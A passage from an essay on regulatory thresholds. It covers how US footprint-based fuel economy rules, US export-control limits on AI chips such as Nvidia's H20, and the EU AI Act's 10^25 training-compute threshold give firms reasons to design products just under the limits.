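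This notch is much older than the footprint standard. From 1990 to 2011, cars had to average 27.5 mpg, while trucks had to average only 20 to 23. NHTSA blames the gap for the near disappearance of the station wagon, which counted as a car. Families who might have bought one moved to minivans and then to crossovers, which are built like cars but are taller, and most of them count as trucks.

For these vehicles, class matters more than footprint. In Kiso's data for 2001, sport utility vehicles had an average footprint of 46.0 square feet and averaged 20.9 mpg, while cars had an average footprint of 43.8 square feet and averaged 29.0 mpg. A single curve would have given the two groups similar targets despite this difference in fuel economy.

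By 2025, 68% of new light-duty vehicles met the legal definition of a truck. NHTSA judged that most of these could not realistically drive off road, had little value for carrying cargo, and had features added "solely to meet regulatory definitions". The agency was arguing for a new definition at the time, so it had reason to put this strongly. But manufacturers would have little reason to make a vehicle designed to carry children to school meet a test for off-road driving unless doing so made them money.

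### What the models predicted

*Design incentives to increase vehicle size* (Whitefoot and Skerlos, 2012) simulates how carmakers would respond to the footprint standard, which was still new. Its model has a few large companies with power over prices, whereas Ito and Sallee assume perfect competition. Each company can change its vehicles' dimensions, add fuel-saving technology, trade acceleration for fuel economy, and set new prices. The companies respond to one another until they reach an equilibrium, where none can earn more by changing only its own designs or prices.

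The effect on vehicle size depends on how much buyers value size and acceleration. Nobody knows this exactly, so Whitefoot and Skerlos ran the model on 473 vehicles under a wide range of assumptions. Average size rose in 20 of 21 scenarios, Science & Enterprise reported. It did not rise in the scenario where buyers cared very little about size and a great deal about acceleration.

Where vehicle size rose, the sales-weighted average grew by 2% to 32%, which lowered fuel economy by 1 to 4 mpg. Carbon dioxide emissions from one year's vehicles were 5% to 15% higher than if sizes had stayed the same. The incentive to increase size was stronger for light trucks than for cars, which Whitefoot and Skerlos thought could make roads more dangerous.

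The forecast increase in vehicle size, 2% to 32%, is so wide a range that it would be hard to prove wrong. *CAFE standards create profit incentive for larger vehicles* (Moore, 2011), a University of Michigan press release, gives the range as 1 to 16 square feet and quotes Skerlos as expecting the answer to be "probably somewhere in the middle". That would be about 8 square feet, more than half the difference between a Honda Fit and a Chrysler 300.

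In Kiso's simulations, by contrast, replacing a flat standard with a footprint standard that produced the same average fuel economy had little effect on buyers or total petrol use, although makers of large vehicles did better under the footprint standard. Carmakers in Kiso's model respond by changing fuel economy, while those in Whitefoot and Skerlos's can also redesign the vehicle, which probably explains most of the disagreement.

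### What happened to American vehicles

Between 2011 and 2022, the average footprint of new vehicles rose by about 4%, while cars fell from about 65% of sales to 40%, according to a 2023 article by Resources for the Future. The growth in footprint is near the bottom of Whitefoot and Skerlos's range, even after eleven years, but the shift from cars to trucks is large.

Much of the growth probably came from that shift. NHTSA found that average footprints within each type of vehicle had been stable since 2012. Sedans and wagons grew the most, by 3.4%, which is roughly equivalent to widening a Toyota Corolla's track by about two inches. Partisan politics is unlikely to explain the finding, because the agency published it under the Biden administration in 2024 and repeated it under the Trump administration in 2025, in a proposal that attacked most of the 2024 rule.

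In Kiso's 2001 data, the average light truck had a footprint of about 51 square feet, 7 more than the average car. If a quarter of all sales moved from average cars to average trucks, the overall average footprint would rise by about 1.8 square feet, or nearly 4%. If those sales went instead to sport utility vehicles, which are much smaller than pickups, it would rise by only about 1%. By this rough estimate, the change in mix could explain anything from about a third to nearly all of the growth.

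NHTSA concludes that the footprint curves did not lead carmakers to change the size of their vehicles much. Sizes probably did stay fairly stable, but that may be an effect of the curves, because a flat standard that became stricter every year would have given carmakers good reason to shrink their vehicles. Preventing that shrinkage was part of NHTSA's purpose. The extra fuel used depends on the difference between the sizes people now drive and the smaller ones they might have driven under a flat standard, which before-and-after comparisons can't measure.

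Resources for the Future cites an Environmental Protection Agency estimate that larger vehicles and the shift from cars to trucks together raised average emission rates by about 10%. The Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago reports that the standards saved over a third less fuel than the government had projected, partly for the same reasons. Officials had expected light trucks to make up 36% of the market in 2018, but they made up 52%.

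### How much the rule caused

Resources for the Future compared the credits carmakers could earn by changing their vehicles with what buyers would pay for the changes. At 2022 credit prices, a carmaker that increased a vehicle's footprint from 45 to 55 square feet, without changing its fuel economy, earned about $2,700 in credits. Buyers valued the extra ten square feet at about $12,000. Turning a car into a light truck earned about $3,100 in credits, and buyers would pay about $8,900 more for all-wheel drive.

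A carmaker will enlarge a vehicle if what buyers will pay for the extra size plus the value of the credits exceeds the cost. On these figures, the credits change the decision only when the ten square feet cost between $12,000 and $14,700 to add. If they cost less, the carmaker would add them without the credits, and if they cost more, the credits are not enough. The range for converting a car to a truck is proportionally wider, from $8,900 to $12,000, which suggests that the boundary between the two classes distorts design more than the slope does.

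Both comparisons probably overstate the rule's role. Enlarging a vehicle also makes it burn more fuel, so the manufacturer loses some of the credits, and all-wheel drive is only part of trucks' appeal. Even so, a few thousand dollars per vehicle is a lot of money in an industry that sells millions, and Resources for the Future considers it enough to affect how manufacturers approach size and classification.

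Petrol also became much cheaper after the middle of 2014 and stayed below its 2012 price until 2022, so buyers had less reason to avoid large vehicles. Cheap petrol and the standards may have reinforced each other. When buyers care less about fuel economy, companies find their standards harder to meet, so credits and truck classifications become more valuable to them.

The evidence that American carmakers responded to the rule is therefore much weaker than the evidence from Japan. Whitefoot and Skerlos rely on simulations, as does Kiso, and the other figures are trends or estimates of incentives. Buyers' tastes could not explain why Japanese cars clustered at exact weights, but American buyers want all-wheel drive and a high seat, so either taste or the regulation could explain a cluster of vehicles on the truck side of the boundary. The timing doesn't isolate the effect of footprint targets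 either, because from 2012 the government combined them with stricter standards and credit trading across the whole country.

From this evidence, I think buyers' tastes caused most of the shift to trucks, the class boundary caused a smaller part, and the footprint slope had little visible effect.

### Flatter curves, one class, and trading

NHTSA acknowledged in its 2025 proposal that steep curves encourage carmakers to enlarge vehicles, while flat ones require far more technology in large vehicles. Whitefoot and Skerlos recommended flatter curves, which would make it harder for companies to lower their targets by enlarging their vehicles. This has a precedent, since the truck curve has been flat for the largest vehicles from the beginning.

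The proposal did include flatter curves, but for a different reason. When the agency fitted new lines to recent vehicles, fuel economy varied less with footprint than it had in 2008. The new curves are still based on the line-fitting that Ito and Sallee criticise.

Ito would go further. In the Chicago institute's summary, he recommends dropping footprint, ending the separate treatment of cars and trucks, and making the credit market more transparent. Congress would have to agree to the first two changes, because the law requires NHTSA to set separate standards for cars and trucks and to base them on at least one attribute related to fuel economy. NHTSA could still make the curves nearly flat without Congress.

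Credit trading is the remedy with the best theoretical support, and it was part of the American system for over a decade. Kiso estimated that trading between companies lowers the cost of reaching a given average fuel economy by $110 million to $140 million. NHTSA proposed to end it from model year 2028, arguing that it had become a windfall for companies that make only electric vehicles and took money that other makers could have spent on improving their own vehicles. The case for a slope is stronger without trading.

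### The rules in 2026

NHTSA issued its final rule in September 2026. The new standards correspond to a fleet average of about 34.9 mpg in 2031, compared with a projected 50.4 under the previous rules and 30.1 in model year 2024, according to the Associated Press article *Trump admin lowers fuel economy standards. Detroit automakers welcome change* (2026). *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (NHTSA, 2026) also changes how the agency classifies vehicles. *Your Truck Could Be Considered A 'Car' Thanks To This Federal Rule* (Cuccio, 2026) describes the old boundary between cars and trucks as a loophole that most carmakers had used.

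Under the 2025 proposal, a vehicle would count as a truck only if it had real off-road ability, measured by features such as ground clearance, or could carry and tow heavy loads. Many crossovers would be reclassified as cars. This would lower the average fuel economy of both classes without changing any vehicle, because crossovers burn more fuel than the cars they would join and less than the trucks they would leave. If a company sells equal numbers of cars at 35 mpg, crossovers at 28 and pickups at 20, reclassifying the crossovers lowers its car average from 35 to about 31 and its truck average from about 23 to 20. NHTSA therefore planned to redraw the curves at the same time.

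The new boundary is still a notch, but crossing it would cost carmakers more. They can no longer rely on all-wheel drive that buyers want anyway, and would have to build vehicles that can do more of what a truck does. Some may still find it worthwhile to raise a crossover's body a little, which would make it burn more fuel. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the industry's trade group, supported looser standards in its *Comments on NHTSA SAFE III NPRM* (2026) but called additional lead time for the new classification "an acute need".

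How much these standards affect vehicle designs depends on what a company loses by missing them, which is now very little. NPR's *The Trump administration weakens fuel efficiency standards for new cars* (2026) reports that Congress removed the fines in July 2025, and EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) repealed the parallel greenhouse gas standards, which also used footprint. In Ito and Sallee's model, the hidden subsidy for size shrinks as compliance becomes less valuable, so it should now be close to zero. But Japan's fine was also trivial, and its carmakers still added weight to reach the next step.

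## Performance limits in US export controls on AI chips

Economists had to infer from weight data that Japanese carmakers were designing cars to fit the steps in the rules, but with AI chips the motive is on the public record. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export chips to China if their performance exceeds certain limits. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has designed several products to stay under those limits, including the A800, the H800 and the H20.

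These rules aim to limit China's ability to develop AI and supercomputers for military use and surveillance, and they are indexed to the performance of a single chip. Because the government normally refuses licences to export chips above the performance limit, a chipmaker that wants Chinese customers has a strong reason to keep each chip below it.

### The 2022 limits

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, set the first limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A chip needed a licence for China only if it met two tests, one for processing and one for bandwidth.

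The processing test multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip met the test if it scored 4,800 or more, which it could do by performing 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Most AI chips can work with several lengths of number, so the Bureau used whichever gave the highest score. It took the highest speed listed in the maker's manual or brochure, which was sensible because makers have an incentive to advertise high speeds.

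The bandwidth test measured how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly pass intermediate results to one another. A fast chip with slow links spends much of its time waiting for data. A chip met this test if it could send and receive a total of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. The Bureau did not count traffic to volatile memory, the fast working memory that holds the numbers a chip is using.

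Nvidia's A100 only just met both tests, with a processing score of 4,992 and links that run at 600 GB/s, so the Bureau probably set the limits with this chip in mind. A chip needed a licence only if it met both tests, so Nvidia had to lower just one figure, and it chose link speed. The A800, introduced in November 2022, has the A100's processing power but 400 GB/s links. Nvidia also cut the links of the much faster H100 from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s to make the H800. The H800 has a processing score of 15,832, more than three times the limit, but it did not need a licence because its links were slower than 600 GB/s.

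Slower links made these chips worse for training, but not by enough to keep Chinese developers from using them. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software its engineers wrote to make better use of the slow links. A year after its first rule, the Bureau had already concluded that some chips the limits did not cover offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

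### Measuring density

The Bureau of Industry and Security's replacement, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), took effect that November and dropped the bandwidth test. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, says Nvidia had designed its chips for China around bandwidth. A chip with a high enough processing score now needed a licence however slow its links were.

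The Bureau also rewrote the processing score. Commenters had complained that the industry has no consistent definition of an "operation", which left room to re-measure a chip instead of changing it. The new score, total processing performance, counts one specific calculation, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third:

total processing performance = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add calculations per second × bits per number

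The 2 is there because the industry counts each multiply-and-add as two operations. The A100 still scores 4,992.

A limit on each chip has an obvious weakness, because a maker can sell two chips of half the size. The Bureau said that it wanted to stop customers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that would be as powerful together as a restricted chip. It therefore added another measure:

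performance density = total processing performance ÷ area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres

Suppose a chip has a score of 6,000 and an area of 800 mm², so its density is 7.5. If the maker cuts the design in half, each half has a score of 3,000 and an area of 400 mm², and its density is still 7.5.

The upper of the 2023 rule's two tiers covers any chip with a score of at least 4,800, and any chip with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. At that density, a chip scoring 4,800 has an area of about 811 mm², close to the largest that manufacturers can print in one piece. Dividing it into three would give chips of about 270 mm² that score 1,600 each, and all three would still need a licence.

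A chip that scores 4,800 can be split into four chips that score 1,200 each, and none of them needs a license. The density test therefore makes splitting less attractive but doesn't rule it out. A buyer would have to link many more chips to get the same computing power, and every extra link costs money and slows the work.

The lower tier covers weaker chips that, in the Bureau's judgement, a buyer with enough money could still use to train large AI systems. It includes chips with a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could ship these chips under an exception if they notified the Bureau first.

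A maker can also lower a chip's density by using more silicon for the same amount of processing. A density limit allows more processing power on a larger chip, just as Japan's fuel-economy standard allows more fuel use by a heavier car, so the maker has a reason to add area. Modern silicon is expensive, which limits how far this can go. The Bureau also counts only silicon with the three-dimensional transistors of newer manufacturing processes, presumably so that makers cannot add cheap, older silicon to lower the density.

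The rule exempts a chip that scores below 4,800 if its maker neither designs nor markets it for data centres. Most gaming chips are therefore exempt, but the exemption depends partly on how a company describes its product.

### The H20

The 2023 limits left little room for data-centre chips that needed no licence. To avoid the licence requirement, a chip scoring above 2,400 needed a performance density below 1.6, which took more than 1,500 mm² of silicon, nearly twice what manufacturers can print in one piece. A chip scoring just below 2,400 needed a density below 3.2, which took at least 750 mm².

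Nvidia's H20 fits this space closely. Analysts reported in November 2023 that it performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 2,368, about 1% below the limit. Its silicon has the same area as the H100's, about 814 mm², so its density is 2.9. The H20 is in effect an H100 with most of its processing power removed. Nvidia adapted the same architecture, Hopper, to the export restrictions, according to heise online's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules* (2025).

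The H20 was much stronger on other measures. The export rules did not limit link bandwidth, so Nvidia gave it 900 GB/s links, as fast as the H100's and more than twice as fast as the H800's. Its memory was also faster than the H100's.

The table lists the limits, including the 2025 and 2026 changes, alongside the chips. The figures for AMD's MI325X and the H200, except the H200's links and density, come from *BIS Reverses Course*, a blog post by the hardware vendor Introl. The other chip figures are rounded from published specifications, and the densities are calculated from them. A dash means a rule sets no limit on that attribute. For the MI325X, the table gives only the two figures that the 2026 rule limits.

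| Limit or chip | Processing score | Chip-to-chip bandwidth, GB/s | Performance density | Memory bandwidth, GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 limit (both tests) | 4,800 or more | 600 or more | – | – |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | 3,350 |
| October 2023 limit, upper tier | 4,800 or more | – | – | – |
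| Upper tier, smaller chips | 1,600 or more | – | 5.92 or more | – |
| October 2023 limit, lower tier | 2,400 to under 4,800 | – | 1.6 to under 5.92 | – |
| Lower tier, denser chips | 1,600 or more | – | 3.2 to under 5.92 | – |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | 4,000 |
| April 2025 licence requirement | – | as high as the H20's | – | as high as the H20's |
| January 2026 ceiling for case-by-case review | under 21,000 | – | – | under 6,500 |
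| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | 4,800 |
| MI325X | 20,800 | | | 6,000 |

### Why memory bandwidth mattered

Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can read from and write to its working memory. Neither the 2022 rule nor the 2023 rule limited it, so Nvidia could raise it freely. Memory bandwidth turned out to be the most important chip specification for inference.

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A conventional model uses all its parameters for each token, so the chip has to read them all from memory. For a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each, that means reading 70 gigabytes per token. At 4,000 GB/s, the H20 can do this about 57 times a second, while the H100, at 3,350 GB/s, can do it about 48 times.

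The arithmetic takes far less time. Each parameter needs about two operations per piece, or 140 billion for the whole model, and the H20 can perform about 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second. It could do the calculations for more than 2,000 pieces a second if the memory were fast enough. When it writes for a single user, over 97% of its processing power sits idle. Nvidia removed about 85% of the H100's processing power to make the H20, but the loss would barely affect a chip used this way.

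This is an extreme case, because a company usually answers many users at once. The chip can then read the parameters once for all of them, which uses more of its processing power and reduces the H20's advantage. But the chip also keeps a separate running record of each user's conversation in memory, so memory bandwidth remains important. In training, by contrast, the chip processes a great deal of text each time it reads the parameters, so processing power is usually the limit. Verdict (2025), citing Bloomberg, likewise reports that the H20 falls short of Nvidia's best chips for training but suits inference.

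Inference also became more important after 2023, because developers learned to make models more capable by letting them compute for longer on each question. According to heise online, Chinese companies at first rejected Nvidia's export chips, then ordered more H20s in early 2025 to run DeepSeek's models. Some companies may have been stocking up, since many expected the new administration to restrict the chip.

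### The 2025 licence requirement

On 9 April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips) or a combination of the two, according to a securities filing (Nvidia, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the requirement also covered AMD's equivalent, the MI308. The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, which explains why it went back to the speed of the links, an attribute it had stopped measuring 18 months earlier.

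The filing gives no numbers for the new limits and defines them only by reference to the H20. This makes it hard to design a chip that complies, because a maker doesn't know how far below the H20 it has to go or which combinations count. Other chipmakers have the same difficulty, even if they aren't trying to build chips just under the limit.

After the rules changed, Nvidia first expected charges of up to $5.5 billion. The final charge was $4.5 billion, for unsold H20s and commitments to buy parts, according to its May results (Nvidia, 2025). H20 sales in that quarter were $4.6 billion. Nvidia lost much more from the rule change than a Japanese carmaker that had added 40 kg to a car to reach a weight step. The carmaker could still sell the car when the government moved the step, but Nvidia had designed the H20 for one country's customers and one version of the rules.

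### Evasion or compliance

Officials have described such chips as a problem that the rules should solve. The Bureau wrote in 2023 that it was adding the density test "to prevent technical workarounds". That December, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, told a defence forum that if a company redesigned a chip to get around a particular limit and the chip still enabled AI, she would control it the next day.

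Nvidia maintains that it did what the law required. In 2022 it said the A800 met the government's test and could not be programmed to exceed the limit. The second claim was relevant because the rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the restricted bandwidth. News reports have often described the later chips in similar terms. For example, Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025) calls the H20 part of a product line that Nvidia explicitly designed to comply with earlier curbs.

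Nvidia has the stronger legal argument. The Bureau chose and published a limit, and companies are entitled to sell chips that fall below it. In 2022 the Bureau invited comments on whether a different scope would be better. When a commenter later suggested that companies' compliance programmes reduced the need for more controls, the Bureau replied that such programmes "are designed to follow the rules as they are written", which is what Nvidia did.

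The A800 and H800 come close to gaming, in the sense of escaping a duty without serving its purpose. To make them, Nvidia changed one attribute and left processing power and memory alone, and the Bureau said they were nearly as good for training as the originals. The H20 is a better example of compliance. It lacks most of the H100's processing power, and the 2023 rule was mainly about training, where that loss matters most.

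Officials can argue that the Bureau was never concerned only with training, since the 2023 rule also mentions China's use of advanced chips in the "development and deployment" of AI models, and deployment means inference. But the Bureau made the mistake of testing only the kind of performance that matters most for training. Chip companies then had every reason to improve inference performance as much as possible, because buyers would pay for it and the rule didn't limit it.

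There is also a practical case for Raimondo's approach. The government was watching a handful of products from two companies, so it could decide whether each new chip defeated the purpose of the rule. Japan's transport ministry could hardly have done that for more than a thousand car versions a year. The drawback is that companies can no longer rely on a published limit to know what they may sell.

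### The 2026 ceiling

The administration then loosened the policy. In late July 2025, as part of a trade truce, it signalled that it might allow H20 sales after all (Fortune, 2025). On 8 December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 and AMD the MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to a law firm's summary on JD Supra.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Chips still need a licence, but the Bureau now considers applications case by case for chips with a processing performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. It still expects to refuse applications for chips at or above either limit.

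The H200 has nearly seven times the processing score of the H20, which the same administration had restricted nine months earlier. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, said in a press release, "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology, while protecting national security" (quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*). Chips have become much faster since 2022, so a fixed limit covers more and more ordinary products. But the H200 was already on sale when the government restricted the H20, so the change in policy explains more of the reversal than changes in technology do.

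The MI325X scores 20,800, within 1% of the new limit. AMD was already selling the chip when the Bureau set the limit just above its score, and the rule mentions the chip by name. The H20 was about as close to its own limit, but it was designed to fit under a limit that already existed. A product just below a limit is therefore evidence that it was designed to meet the limit only if the limit came first.

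The 2026 rule seems to draw on experience with the earlier chips. Its index now includes memory bandwidth, and the definition is hard to sidestep. It covers memory both inside and outside the chip's package, and any memory traffic that the exporter leaves out of the interconnect bandwidth figure must count as memory bandwidth. The exporter must report both bandwidth figures, along with memory capacity and peak power use, and explain any change in the specifications since the product's launch.

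An independent laboratory in the United States with no financial stake in the sale must now test a sample from every shipment and confirm that the chips perform no better than the export license application says. Product brochures are no longer sufficient evidence.

The most effective change may be a limit on quantity. A maker's total exports of a product to China and Macau, measured in processing performance, can be no more than half of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The Bureau says the policy covers only chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. A chip designed only for China, as the H20 was, would have no American sales, so its export limit would be zero and a maker would gain nothing from designing another such chip to fit under the new ceiling.

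A chip that falls under the performance limit is not guaranteed a licence, which also weakens the incentive to design chips to fit the limit. But officials with discretion over licences can be pressured in other ways. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

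The Bureau has since turned to who receives the chips. In guidance that Holland & Knight (2026) described in June, it confirmed that chips in both tiers of the 2023 rule need a licence when they go to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. In November it issued a rule restricting sales to third-party data centres in those countries and requiring licences for five more countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

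Despite the higher ceiling, Nvidia's forecast of $130 billion in revenue for the current quarter still assumes no data-centre computing revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

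## The European Union's training-compute threshold

Nvidia could design the H20 to fit just under an American limit because the limit was public. Companies that train AI models know the European Union's threshold just as precisely. Under the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, a company takes on extra duties if it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can competently do a wide range of tasks.

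Legislators wanted these duties to reduce systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm (to public health or security, for example) that comes specifically from the most capable models. Article 51 therefore covers models with "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the article presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission publishes an official copy of the law online as *Article 51*.

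The company that puts a model on the EU market is its provider, even if it trained the model in another country. The provider of a systemic-risk model has to evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against cyberattack. If it fails to, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The threshold is a notch, because a model that took exactly 10^25 operations to train falls outside the presumption, while one that took 1.1 × 10^25 brings the same list of duties as one that took a hundred times as many.

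### Notification, rebuttal and designation

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding but describe how the Commission will enforce the Act, ask developers to estimate a model's total training compute before pretraining starts. Developers have booked their chips by then, so they should know roughly how much compute they will use. If the estimate is below 10^25 floating-point operations, the provider has to keep tracking the total, because later work on the model also counts.

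The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how the provider reached it. The provider may also argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof and can offer benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model isn't finished. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe, because it regards a dangerous model as dangerous even when it is well guarded. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the case.

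A rebuttal should be easier the further a model is behind the leaders, because the Commission compares it with the most advanced models at the time of notification. The Commission also considers how far the training compute exceeds the threshold, so a model slightly above 10^25 has a better chance than one at 10^26. If the Commission accepts the rebuttal, the duties end, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

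The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel, using criteria in Annex XIII that include parameters, modality and number of users. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The possibility of designation weakens the incentive to stop just short of 10^25, as case-by-case licensing weakened the incentive to design chips to fit a limit. But a developer can expect designation to be slower and less certain than classification by a numerical threshold.

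### What counts towards 10^25

The Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, and the Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. That includes pretraining, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset) and the generation of private synthetic data. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100.

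The Commission leaves out several kinds of work:

- evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave
- research that improves the model only through what the staff learn from it
- generation of synthetic data that is publicly available
- training of auxiliary models, such as the ones that score answers during reinforcement learning
- training of the parent model, or teacher, in distillation

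Providers may estimate the total from the hardware or from the model's design. The hardware formula is

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

Ten thousand H100 chips with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed, perform about 4.9 × 10^18 operations a second. They would reach 10^25 in a little over 23 days. For most large language models, the other method is

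compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 9 × 10^24 operations on 15 trillion tokens and 1.02 × 10^25 on 17 trillion, so a developer can cross the threshold by adding data without changing the model's size.

Either estimate only has to be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30%. This is reasonable for a figure that a company calculates before training, but it makes the threshold imprecise. If a run actually takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations, an estimate of 9.3 × 10^24 is within the margin, and the provider would not notify the Commission. The Commission expects providers to document their assumptions, which should deter deliberately low estimates. It can do less to stop a developer from choosing whichever of several honest methods gives the lowest estimate.

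### A developer planning 1.2 × 10^25

Suppose a developer would train a model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations if there were no law, and every 10^24 operations cost €4 million. A run at the threshold would then cost €40 million. This price is hypothetical, but it fits the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), which put the cost of such a run at tens of millions of euros.

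The last 2 × 10^24 operations cost €8 million. Suppose they would improve the model enough to bring in another €11 million, so that giving them up loses the developer €3 million. If complying with the systemic-risk duties would cost €5 million over the model's life, the developer is €2 million better off stopping at exactly 10^25. If compliance would cost only €2 million, the developer is better off training the model as planned and notifying the Commission.

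Small cuts in training compute lose a developer little money, because a developer that plans well stops where one more operation is barely worth its price. If the loss grows with the square of the cut, and giving up 10^24 operations loses €0.75 million, then giving up 3 × 10^24 loses €6.75 million. If compliance costs €5 million, any developer planning to use between 10^25 and about 1.26 × 10^25 operations would cut to 10^25. Models would then cluster at the threshold and leave a gap just above it, as expected in theory for any notch.

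A company planning to train a model with 10^26 operations would have to cut nine-tenths of them to stay within the EU's threshold of 10^25, and no plausible compliance cost would make that worthwhile. So the threshold mostly affects the decisions of second-tier developers, whose models are least likely to be among the most dangerous.

The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold weakens the incentive to stay under it. If the developer thinks there is an even chance of designation, staying below the threshold saves it only €2.5 million on average, less than the €3 million it loses by training a smaller model, so it would train the larger one. A good chance of successfully rebutting the larger model's classification has a similar effect, because the developer would pay for compliance for less time.

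The threshold becomes harmful if the developer can restore the lost ability through work that doesn't count toward it. If that work cost €1 million, a compliance cost of €2 million would be enough to keep the developer under the threshold, with a model as capable as the one it first planned.

### Adapting someone else's model

Many companies adapt models that other companies trained, but the Act does not specify when they become providers of the adapted models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company becomes the provider if its adaptation uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it should use a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model.

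The test is relative because training a model on the same new data takes more compute when the model has more parameters. Under a fixed compute threshold, a company could modify a small model much more than a large one before becoming its provider.

If the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, another company can use 9 × 10^24 more to modify it without becoming a provider. If it uses 1.1 × 10^25, it becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model and has to notify the Commission. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications were large enough to meet this criterion in 2025 and called it "primarily forward-looking".

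Because of the one-third rule, a model can exceed the main threshold without any company normally having to notify the Commission. Suppose one company trains and releases a model using 8 × 10^24 operations, and another trains it further with 2.5 × 10^24, for a total of 1.05 × 10^25. The second company added only 31% of the original compute, and the first had no part in the extra training. The Commission could still designate the model, or decide that the change was significant despite the percentage. Partners could not arrange such a split by contract, because the Commission counts work done on a provider's behalf as the provider's own.

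### Ability that the count misses

Developers can make a model more capable without adding to its official training-compute total. They can start from an existing model, train a small model on a strong model's answers, or let the finished model compute for longer on each question. Most developers use these methods to save money, so their use doesn't show that anyone is avoiding the law.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposes a legal fix for each. The paper predates the Commission's guidelines and covers both the AI Act and an American executive order, since revoked, that had a threshold of 10^26.

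Pistillo and Villalobos were concerned that the American order left it unclear whether fine-tuning compute counted. They found that fine-tuning raises a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it uses 14.4% as much compute as the original training, so they recommended counting it above 15%. The EU is stricter about a provider's own fine-tuning, all of which counts, but looser about fine-tuning by outsiders, for whom the threshold is one-third. The Commission's looser test for outsiders seems defensible, because a 2% improvement is modest and, as Pistillo and Villalobos accept, fine-tuning usually refines a model's general abilities without adding much to them.

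For reused models, including distilled ones, they suggest that regulators count up to about ten times the compute actually used. A distilled model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations could then have a legal total of 2 × 10^25. They propose a similar correction for model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it instead of starting again. They estimate that expansion saves 20% to 76% of the compute, so a model would reach the threshold after 8 × 10^24 actual operations at the low end and 2.4 × 10^24 at the high end.

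The guidelines have since closed part of this gap. A developer that builds existing weights (the trained values of a model's parameters) into a new model must now count the compute used to train them. The rule does not cover distillation, because the student model is trained on the teacher's answers and does not contain the teacher's weights.

Correction factors would make a simple index harder to use. A developer can count the operations it used, but it can only guess how many it would have needed without the shortcut. Pistillo and Villalobos admit that their figures come from experiments not designed to measure such savings. If regulators always applied the full factor of ten, any distilled model trained with more than 10^24 operations would exceed the threshold, including many small models built to run cheaply. The rebuttal procedure could exempt them, but each developer would have to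 prepare a case.

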